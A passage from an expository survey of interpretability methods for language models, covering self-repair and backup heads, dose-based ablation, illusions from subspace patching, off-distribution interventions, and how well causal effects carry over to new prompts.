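Unlike the bypass in the cancelling example with M and B, the opposition here depends on the component itself, as in the case of the pill and thrombosis. Ablating the name movers measures only the net effect, so a researcher has to hold head 10.7 fixed to measure their own contribution.

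### Every ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair in general works like copy suppression. On this account, the compensating components already respond to a component in the normal run, and ablating it only removes what they were responding to. The paper tests this by gradually weakening a component.

The task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. The outcome is the mean logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the mean logit of the tokens for the wrong verdict. The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict.

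Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v then amounts to a dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between its values on the true and false statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it has on the paired statement. For example, if a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, a dose of −1 on the true statement changes the value from 3 to 1.

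| Value the neuron is set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation, in the last row, reverses this neuron's signal at double strength on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, rather than removing it. Mean ablation can also go wrong. If the two activations are 2.1 and 1.9 and the dataset mean is 2.5, the dose on the true statement is 5. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that conventional ablations give a different, uncontrolled dose on every prompt, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

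To measure how a later neuron responds, Ahmad and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the statement with the core at dose λ and record the outcome.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the same dose, and store the later neuron's activation.
3. Repeat the first run with the later neuron set to the stored value. The fall in the outcome is the neuron's contribution, E.

They propose that, for doses between −1 and 1, this contribution follows a straight line:

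E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what a neuron contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A component with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay. For one counterweight in Mistral, on true statements, own is −0.404 and γ is −0.399. Its contribution, own + γ × dose, is −0.80 at dose 1, −0.40 at dose 0, and about 0 at dose −1. Removing the core's signal, which takes the dose from 1 to 0, halves the neuron's opposition to the right verdict. An ablation study would count this gain of 0.40 as self-repair, although the neuron's own and γ have not changed.

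### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues selected neurons and other directions whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted a line to each direction's contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65% of the variance in Mistral, 80% in Gemma, and about 90% in Llama and Qwen.

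The predictions are good but do not show that the response is exactly linear. The new doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would do fairly well. A quadratic curve cut the squared prediction error (in units of the measurement error) to about a sixth. The curvature is small, since adding a quadratic term hardly changed γ. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levels off, so Ahmad and colleagues claim a linear response only for doses between −1 and 1.

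The study covers a single true-or-false task with a one-word answer, and choosing directions by vocabulary may have favoured counterweights. The ratio of 52 to 16 is therefore weak evidence about components in general. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of γ from how well the core's output weights align with the later component's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). But they could not use this alignment to distinguish a counterweight from a relay, because it does not predict the sign of γ.

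They also applied the method to the IOI circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten heads in later layers that the core could reach, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, −0.886. The response of the other negative name mover, 11.10, was curved but became nearly linear once they controlled head 10.7 along with the core.

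The backup name movers fit the account less well. Five of them followed the line, with slopes between −0.018 and −0.127. The slopes add up to −0.31, so removing the core's signal should raise their combined contribution by about 0.31. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11. The figures are not directly comparable, because Gong and colleagues ablated a third name mover and counted only direct effects. Still, the gap is large enough that the backups may also respond in a way the measured slopes do not capture.

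A component can also have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the normal run. For example, a head with own = 0.3 and γ = −0.3 contributes nothing at dose 1 and 0.3 at dose 0. Ahmad and colleagues would call this head a counterweight, though most people would call it a dormant backup.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues describe backups as components that become important only after the model is damaged. Their formal argument for looking at the damaged model applies to the OR gate. While M is 1, ablating B has no effect and the gradient with respect to B is zero, so B can't be distinguished from a component with no connection to the output until M is 0.

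Their method, conditional co-ablation, takes a set of primary components and ranks all the others:

1. Ablate a candidate in the intact model and measure how much the logits change.
2. Ablate the primary components, then ablate the candidate as well, and measure how much the logits change between these two runs.
3. Subtract the first change from the second. The candidates with the largest increase are the likely backups.

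The method measures a change as the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, so it does not require the right answer. For GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set, it takes two runs for each of the 141 other heads plus two reference runs, or 284 runs per prompt.

A randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone, a version of AtP*, and 76% for measuring the candidates only after the ablation. To test whether any comparable damage would work as well, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in damage to the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the 94% fell to about 40%, no better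 than chance.

They then tested whether the backups' response preserves the answer. With the name movers ablated, they froze the eight documented backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that their method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the random figure varied widely.

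The freezing test shows that changes in these heads help preserve the answer, but it does not show that damage activated them. Freezing an opposing head at its normal output would also make the damaged model worse, because the head would keep lowering the answer's score by the usual amount after the damage had removed part of what raises it.

The method is less accurate outside the IOI backups. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of primary heads, the rank correlation between the scores and how much freezing a head hurt the model was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

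### Repair in larger and compressed models

Gupta and colleagues measured both kinds of response in the same models. They wanted to know why compression, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits or removes some of them, sometimes does little harm. Using IOI prompts, they damaged the heads that retrieve the name and split the result into parts:

harm to the logit difference = lost direct contribution − release of suppression − backup response − rescaling

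"Release" is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract after the damage. The backup response is the net change in the direct contributions of all other undamaged heads and MLPs. Both mechanisms can operate in one model at once. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from release and 0.51 from the backup response.

Repair was weaker in larger Pythia models. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, Pythia-410M recovered slightly more than the full amount, while Pythia-12B still lost 0.38 logits. One reason is that the smaller model had more suppression to remove, about 1.1 logits in the normal run compared with 0.2 in the larger model.

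They also ran a test that froze the selected backup heads, alone or together with the copy-suppression heads, at their normal outputs. The table shows some of the results in logits. A negative harm means the model did better after the damage.

| Model | Lost direct contribution | Harm with normal responses | Harm with backups frozen | Harm with both frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
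| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In Pythia-1B, freezing the backup heads alone made little difference, but freezing both the backup heads and the suppression heads removed all of the repair. When neither group was frozen, the suppression heads did not reduce their suppression. They probably do so only when the backup heads fail to restore the name. If so, the suppression heads serve as a backup for the backup heads, and a researcher who froze only the backup heads would underestimate their contribution to the repair, just as ablating only a name mover underestimates its effect.

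Backup heads still reduce the harm in the larger models. In Pythia-12B, the net attention response was only 0.07 logits, but freezing the 34 selected heads increased the harm by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in different heads may partly cancel in the net response, but they have not tested this.

Simulated compression produced a similar pattern. When the retrieval heads' weights were rounded to 4 bits, the share of the heads' lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily in between. The simulation compressed only selected heads and left the copy-suppression heads unchanged, so ordinary compression could have a different balance of damage and repair.

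Gupta and colleagues also removed the retrieval heads' output from only the input of the later heads. The copy-suppression heads then suppressed less, but the backup heads did not contribute more. So copy suppression depends directly on the retrieval heads, whereas the backups seem to respond to wider changes in the network. This counts against a direct connection from name mover to backup, but Ahmad and colleagues' γ could still describe an indirect one.

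### What would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that the backups' contribution rises when the name movers are ablated, and that freezing the backups does harm. Their predictions differ when the damage is slight. If backups depend on the name movers in a fixed way, even a small weakening should produce a proportionally small response. If damage switches them on, they should do nothing until the signal has fallen far enough.

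Gong and colleagues found that the response grew as they removed one name mover after another, but removing a whole head is too large a step to reveal a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues used smaller steps and found straight lines, which favour a fixed dependence. However, they fitted the lines to averages over hundreds of prompts, which can hide thresholds. On every prompt, a backup might stay inactive until the dose falls to some level, then contribute a full logit. If these levels are spread evenly between doses of 1 and 0 across prompts, the average contribution rises in a straight line as the dose falls, even though it jumps on each prompt.

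Response curves on individual prompts would settle whether backup heads depend on the name movers in a fixed way or change their contribution only once the name movers are damaged enough. Researchers could scale the signal of all three name movers in GPT-2 small from 1 (normal) to 0 (removed) in steps of 0.1 and record each backup head's contribution at every step. If the dependence is fixed, the slope over the first few steps would predict the contribution at 0 on the same prompt. If the heads respond only to enough damage, the curve would start flat and then rise sharply, so the early slope would predict too small a response. The contribution at 1 would also show whether the head opposes the answer, supports it, or does neither in the normal run.

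## Effects that the intervention itself creates

Later components can compensate for an ablation and make the ablated component's effect look too small. An intervention can also produce an effect that the component does not have in ordinary runs. So when a direction in activation space has a large measured effect but hardly correlates with the behaviour, the direction may be a real cause despite the weak correlation, or the intervention may have activated a route to the output that the model never uses on real prompts.

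### Two coordinates and a misleading direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the second case for patches that change an activation along only one direction. Let a be the activation in the run that receives the patch, a′ the activation in the run that supplies it, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

a + (v·a′ − v·a) v

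The patch copies the other run's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v as it was.

Suppose a component has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 depending on some feature of the prompt, but no later component reads it. Later components do read the second coordinate, and the logit difference rises by 3 for each unit of it, but it is 0 on every prompt. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction causally disconnected and the second kind dormant. Now let v be the normalised sum of the two, (1, 1)/√2, and patch from a prompt with −1 into a prompt with +1:

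v·a′ − v·a = −1/√2 − 1/√2 = −√2

patched activation = (1, 0) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The dormant coordinate has moved by −1, so the logit difference falls by 3. No other patch in the table between these two prompts changes the output.

| What the researcher patches | Activation afterwards | Change in logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
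| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction v | (0, −1) | −3 |

The first coordinate varies, and the second affects the output. If v makes an angle θ with the first axis, the patch changes the second, dormant coordinate by −sin 2θ. This change is largest in magnitude at 45°, so a search for the most effective direction will settle on an equal mixture of the two coordinates.

The value along v is +0.71 or −0.71 depending on the feature, so it correlates perfectly with it. This direction would pass both a correlational test and an interventional one, even though the component contributes nothing on any real prompt. The researcher would see a large effect without a correlation only by looking at the dormant coordinate by itself.

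### The order of the names in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in the IOI task. The signal from the S-inhibition heads mostly indicates whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The researchers looked for a direction that carries this signal using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it makes the model answer as if the feature had changed. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, to try to make the model choose the wrong name.

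They searched in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the neuron activations of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had not found to matter much for the task. This MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space cannot affect anything later. They could therefore split the MLP direction exactly into a part that affects the matrix's output and a part that does not. For the residual stream, they used the part that the name movers read.

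| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% would leave the model with no preference between the names on average. Patching the MLP direction reduced the preference by nearly half, but most of this effect disappeared when the ignored part of the direction was left out. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when it was reduced to the part that the name movers read.

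The test sentences used new names and templates, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so such a direction can exist in an MLP that has learned nothing about the task. The researchers expect to find one in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, they found similar directions that changed which fact the model recalled, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome".

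### The objection that these are not illusions

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard the results as facts about how networks represent information. Real prompts produce activations in only part of the activation space, and that part need not be perpendicular to the directions that have no effect on later layers. A direction that the network uses can therefore have a large component that has no effect on later layers.

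Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used. It turns a number x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x. The third value clearly carries the signal. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched along this part from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output rose only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The test would therefore reject a direction that both sides consider genuine.

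However, the 20% comes from the length of the vector. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45. After rescaling, the same patch gives an output of 5, the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes this counterexample, although Wu and colleagues expected it to strengthen their point. The toy network still shows a weakness in the test, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives an output of 5 when reduced to its read part and rescaled. The output is a single number, so the network reads only one direction, and the read parts of both candidates lie along it.

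Wu and colleagues' stronger objection concerns the size of the effect in GPT-2 small. Patching along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own experiments, DAS also reached about 4% in the MLP, compared with 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. The evidence on factual recall is weaker because the researchers trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

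The two sides largely agree on the measurements but interpret them differently. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two meaningful subspaces whose contributions cancel, which the patch would then separate. They find this unlikely because the effect also occurs with random weights and such exact cancellation would have to be common. The patch supports the narrower claim that a researcher can shift the answer by changing the MLP along this direction. But the result of patching the whole MLP is good evidence against the claim that GPT-2 small normally uses this MLP to transmit the order of the names.

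### Activations that no prompt produces

In the example with two coordinates, the patched activation (0, −1) never occurs on a real prompt. Many common interventions produce such off-distribution activations. Zeroing a massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, for instance, moves it about 18 standard deviations from its mean. Later layers have never processed such a value, so their response may reveal little about how they handle ordinary variation.

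Adding noise to the prompt has a similar problem. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) asked a small Gemma-2 model to identify illogical statements. When they replaced words so that the right answer changed, the model's probabilities for the two answers swapped. When they added noise instead, the probabilities became nearly equal. They conclude that noise can damage the model's understanding of the task, but the probabilities would also become equal if the noise had only erased the words that decide the answer. Zhang and Nanda's observation that noise scatters the name movers' attention is more direct evidence of a disrupted mechanism.

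Strong steering takes activations off-distribution because it moves them in a straight line, while natural activations may lie along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), researchers steered a model's predictions from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 towards one with a mean of 700. When the mean reached 500, the predictions were much more spread out than they should have been. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an alternative that first fits the curve and then moves the activation along it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) also links strong steering to a loss of capability through off-distribution activations, but this link is an assumption of its model.

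### Harmless and harmful divergence

An activation can be off-distribution even if each of its values is ordinary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a disc of radius r that contains all the natural activations. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The paper shows that almost any other shape has the same problem.

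Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence between natural and altered activations for three methods in language models: adding the difference between two groups' mean activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. For every method, this distance was larger than the distance between two samples of natural activations. They note that this divergence does not make the conclusions drawn with these methods wrong.

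Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it has no effect on later layers. If W is the next weight matrix and Wd = 0, adding d to an activation h changes nothing after that point, because W(h + d) = Wh. The divergence that they call pernicious activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a network classifies an input as A if any of three hidden units is active. On real class-A inputs, unit 1 or unit 2 is active and unit 3 never is. Adding the mean difference between the classes to one class-B input leaves units 1 and 2 at zero but raises unit 3 to 0.5. The network then classifies the input as A, as the researcher expected, but through a pathway that real class-A inputs don't use.

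A hidden pathway can also change behaviour in situations that the researcher did not test. Grant and colleagues add a context variable to the example. When the variable is low, the altered network still answers "A", but between 0.75 and 1 it answers "C", which the unaltered network would not do. Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. For example, a researcher who wants to show that a direction has no effect may push activations along it beyond their natural range.

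Their remedy is to train the intervention to produce more natural activations:

training loss = error in the behaviour + ε · distance from natural activations

The second term penalises the patched activation for differing from the average of natural activations that already have the feature values the patch is meant to create. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced the divergence without making the intervention less successful. In a synthetic task, a version trained only on closeness to natural activations lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while the success rate stayed above 99%. It also worked better on classes not seen in training. But it reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the divergence is smaller.

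### Tests that separate the two readings

**Does the activation vary naturally?** A researcher can record the values along a direction on many real prompts. If they never vary, the direction cannot explain why the model treats one prompt differently from another. Its constant value may still affect the model's behavior, as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B do. In the example with two coordinates, this test identifies the dormant coordinate but not the direction v, so the researcher should also check whether the part that later layers read varies. This is easy in an MLP, where one matrix determines that part. In the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, however, Makelov and colleagues found that every direction is read by at least one later component.

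She can also check whether the patch combines values that occur together on real prompts. In the example, the values along v and along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 are always equal, but the patch gives them opposite signs. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) proposes dividing the activation space into nearly independent subspaces, so that a patch can change one without producing an unnatural combination.

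**Does the effect appear at natural magnitudes?** Varying the strength of an intervention, as in the self-repair study, shows whether the effect occurs within the range seen on real prompts. An effect that appears only ten standard deviations from the mean is poor evidence about ordinary processing. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends stating steering strength as a fraction of the length of the residual stream vector, because this length grows with model size. This makes models easier to compare, but a small fraction of the total length can still be far outside the natural range along the steered direction.

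The misleading direction passes this test because the patch moves the activation by 1.41, while the two natural activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), are 2 apart. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along a single direction never moves an activation farther than the distance between the two activations used to compute it.

**Does removing the natural variation change behaviour?** If a direction matters because of how it varies, setting it to its average on every prompt should change the model's behaviour. But doing this along v creates the same problem again, because (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5), which activates the dormant coordinate. The researcher has to average the whole component instead, which leaves the output in the example unchanged. She can also compare the effect of patching the direction with the effect of patching the whole component, as *Whose Effect Is It?* does.

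Neither comparison is conclusive. Two parts of a component may cancel each other out, or backup components may hide its effect. A direction also isn't suspect merely because its effect is larger than the whole component's. In the IOI experiment, the direction in the residual stream passed the other checks, but its effect was also larger than the whole component's (140.7% versus 123.6%).

If random directions of the same size change behaviour as much as the chosen direction does, the intervention is probably just disrupting the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested steering vectors, computed from pairs of contrasting examples, in 109 settings. On average, they moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on the study's scale. Random directions of the same length had almost no such effect, and neither did vectors from examples with shuffled labels or directions that disturbed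 unrelated prompts as strongly as the steering vectors did. The study used only 20 random directions per comparison, so it gives a rough estimate of how often a random direction would have an unusually large effect.

A direction that has a larger effect than random directions has a specific effect, but it may still work through a hidden pathway. A random direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions will hardly ever combine a disconnected and a dormant direction in the right proportions, but DAS can find such a combination because it searches for any direction that produces the desired effect. For a trained direction, repeating the whole search in a network that cannot contain the mechanism is more informative than comparing it with random directions. The MLP with random weights was such a network.

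### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In a real model, researchers do not know which successful interventions work through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted such pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the experiments, so they did not change the models' normal answers. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off after an intervention to check whether its success had depended on them. The models' tasks were to make a verb agree with its subject and to choose between "he" and "she".

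Liu and Chen first tried to identify these false successes by their distance from natural activations where they intervened. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures ranked a false success as farther away than a genuine one only 21–46% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations. They suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change decide the answer, while a genuine success often requires a larger change.

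Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range from ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. When the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their ranges, this test ranked false successes above genuine ones 82–100% of the time. When the pathways used unusual combinations of 128 neurons, each within its own range, the test did so only 39–70% of the time in the three larger models. A variant that also accounts for combinations helped in some cases, but no version was reliable in all of them.

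DAS readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways pushed neurons outside their ranges or added new neurons, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mostly on the pathways. Training DAS to keep later layers close to their natural activations reduced this share to below 5% in GPT-2 small, the only model where this was tried. But when DAS was also barred from the directions that carry the real signal, it succeeded less often, and almost all of its remaining successes were false.

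These experiments show how easily a search can find a hidden pathway, but not how common such pathways are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-7B on verb agreement, where 49 of 154 successes relied on such neurons when DAS was barred from using its previous best direction or the direction of greatest variation. Liu and Chen call these only candidates, because forcing neurons back into range can itself disturb the model. The low rate elsewhere is also hard to interpret, because at the same threshold their test detected 80–94% of false successes when planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within it.

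## Whether a measured effect holds on other inputs

Strictly, a measured effect describes only the prompts it was measured on. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that an attention head will matter in the same way on prompts users write after the model is released.

Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 1.2 on short prompts and by 0.4 on long ones. Over a test set with 90% short prompts, the ATE is 1.12. If only 20% of users' prompts are short, the ATE over their prompts is 0.56. A researcher can correct for the difference by reweighting:

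ATE on new prompts = Σ_w (ATE among prompts of kind w) · (share of kind w among the new prompts)

The formula works only if the effect within each kind of prompt is the same in both sets and every kind in the new set also occurs in the old one. If all the test prompts were open-ended questions and the new ones are multiple-choice, reweighting cannot help. She then has to measure the effect on some of the new prompts or give a reason to believe the model handles both kinds alike. In causal inference, the conditions under which an effect carries over to a new setting are called transportability conditions.

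A researcher also has to specify which part of a result should hold on other inputs. On new prompts, the same attention heads may still matter but write different vectors, or they may matter much less.

### From strings of letters to sentences

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tests how much of its influence a set of heads keeps when the prompts change. The model is Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Each prompt contains 200 letters, a mixture of B and C, followed by 50 copies of A, and the model chooses between two words such as "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The count effect is the change in the logit difference between the words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. The researchers search for a set of up to 12 heads that passes two tests: ablating the heads should remove the count effect, and patching in their mean outputs from the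 other count should reproduce it.

The table shows the results of changing the prompts while keeping the selected heads fixed. The ranges cover four orderings of the letters.

| Change after selecting the heads | Share of the effect that ablation removed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 66–92% |
| New numbers of Bs and Cs | 61–84% |
| Answer words "yes" and "no" | 77% |
| Answer words "A" and "B" | 70% |
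| Answer words "cat" and "dog" | 38% |
| Sentences instead of letters (eight heads selected with "yes" and "no") | 43% |

The heads kept most of their influence when the counts changed, but much less of it with some new answer words. When the researchers selected heads for "cat" and "dog", ablation removed 64% of the effect, so part of the loss came from using the old heads. Reordering the letters could make an even larger difference. With eight heads per set, patching the heads selected for one ordering in prompts with another gave recovery scores between −0.84 and 0.89, where 1 is full recovery and a negative score means the patch did worse than no patch.

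In the sentence task, the model reads 16 reports about two states, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and answers whether more reports support one state than the other. Each state word occurs equally often, so counting words does not give the answer. The model was right 77.2% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

| Eight ablated heads | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
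| --- | --- |
| Selected on sentences | 15.2 |
| Selected on letters | 8.2 |
| Random, with the same number in each layer | 0.8 |

The heads selected on letters account for about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, and those selected on sentences for about 56%. In a second set of experiments, with more topics and higher numerical precision, the falls were 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2, all without confidence intervals.

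The result shows that the heads influence both tasks, but not that they weigh evidence in both. The letter task and the sentence task both required a "yes" or "no" answer, so the heads may just help to produce these two words. The poor result for "cat" and "dog" makes this explanation more plausible. Asking for different answer words in the sentence task would test it.

Heads and learned features can also differ in how well their effects carry over to other inputs. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found that denoising head 9.9 of GPT-2 small gave a normalised effect of 1.02 on IOI prompts and 0.96 on reworded ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same model produced fifteen features that each responded to a particular name. Their effects were modest to begin with. Ablating all fifteen left the model correct on 98% of prompts, and the more selective features tended to have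 smaller effects (correlation −0.56). On altered prompts, the features still fired but their effects shrank substantially, so a researcher could still use them to detect a name but not to change the answer.

### Heads that drive a task and heads that represent its concept

A researcher could look from the start for heads that respond similarly to different kinds of prompt, instead of testing heads on new prompts afterwards. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compares such heads with those that have the largest effects. It covers seven concepts, such as "antonym" and "plural", in three formats: open-ended questions in English, the same in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The models are two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

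The researchers rank every head by each of two scores. The first is the average effect of restoring the head's clean output in corrupted prompts of all formats. The second comes from representational similarity analysis, which uses only recorded activity. The researchers compute how similar the head's two outputs are for every pair of prompts, then compute the rank correlation between these similarities and a list that has 1 for pairs with the same concept and 0 for the others. A head gets a high second score if its output on an antonym question in English resembles its output on a multiple-choice antonym question more than its output on an English question about plurals.

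The top heads in the two rankings are mostly different. The two top 20s shared between zero and four heads, depending on the model. But the rankings are somewhat related. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two top 100s shared 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance. Some of this excess may arise because both kinds of head are most common in similar layers.

A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads ranked highest by effect, and a concept vector is the same sum for the heads ranked highest by consistency of representation. For the same concept, function vectors computed from open-ended questions were nearly orthogonal to those computed from multiple-choice questions.

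The steering test used prompts that mixed examples of two tasks, such as finding antonyms and translating into French, and a vector added to push the model towards the first task. Before steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave the beginning of the French translation of "salty" a probability of 49%, and the antonym "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
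| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and answers in the multiple-choice prompts start with the bracket. The function vector therefore carries the format along with the concept. The general pattern was similar to this example. Function vectors steered more strongly when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats.

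A function vector summed in one format steers poorly in another, but the heads behind it remain influential there. When the researchers patched activations from open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones, they again found the heads behind the function vectors and not those behind the concept vectors.

The role of the concept heads is less clear. Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a concept that the prompt already contains. The researchers also report results for the best steering strength they tried, which may exceed what these heads write on ordinary prompts. They suggest that the concept heads may detect the concept while other heads carry out the task, or that the concept heads may be a backup. Conditional co-ablation could test the backup explanation by measuring whether the concept heads gain influence once the function-vector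 heads are ablated.

### Predicting behaviour from attention patterns

A model's recorded activity may predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs even when it does not explain that behavior. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The right answer was "true" for properly nested strings such as "(())" and "false" for strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could classify all these strings correctly either by comparing the numbers or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers for a string like "())(", which has equal numbers but closes a bracket too early. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed from one another in how they classified strings of this new kind.

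Li and colleagues then searched, using only familiar strings, for heads that attend differently to positions where the string has so far had more closing brackets than opening ones. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of the models that mostly followed the rule on those strings, 68% had such a head.

They also tested predictions on models they had set aside. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a random model that follows the nesting rule above a random one that does not.

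| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with a held-out training setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bracket-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay (a training setting) | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The held-out group in the last column is a harder test than the random sample. The random sample includes one-layer models, which are easy to classify because they never learned the nesting rule and never had such a head. The models in the held-out group all have the same depth and weight decay, and their attention patterns still predicted the rule better than chance.

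To test whether the heads implement the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This ablation weakened the rule in models whose heads attend to the misplaced brackets of the new strings. It strengthened the rule in models whose heads attend to the other positions, although both kinds of head were equally good signs that a model follows the rule. The heads that attend to the other positions may be side effects of learning the rule, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

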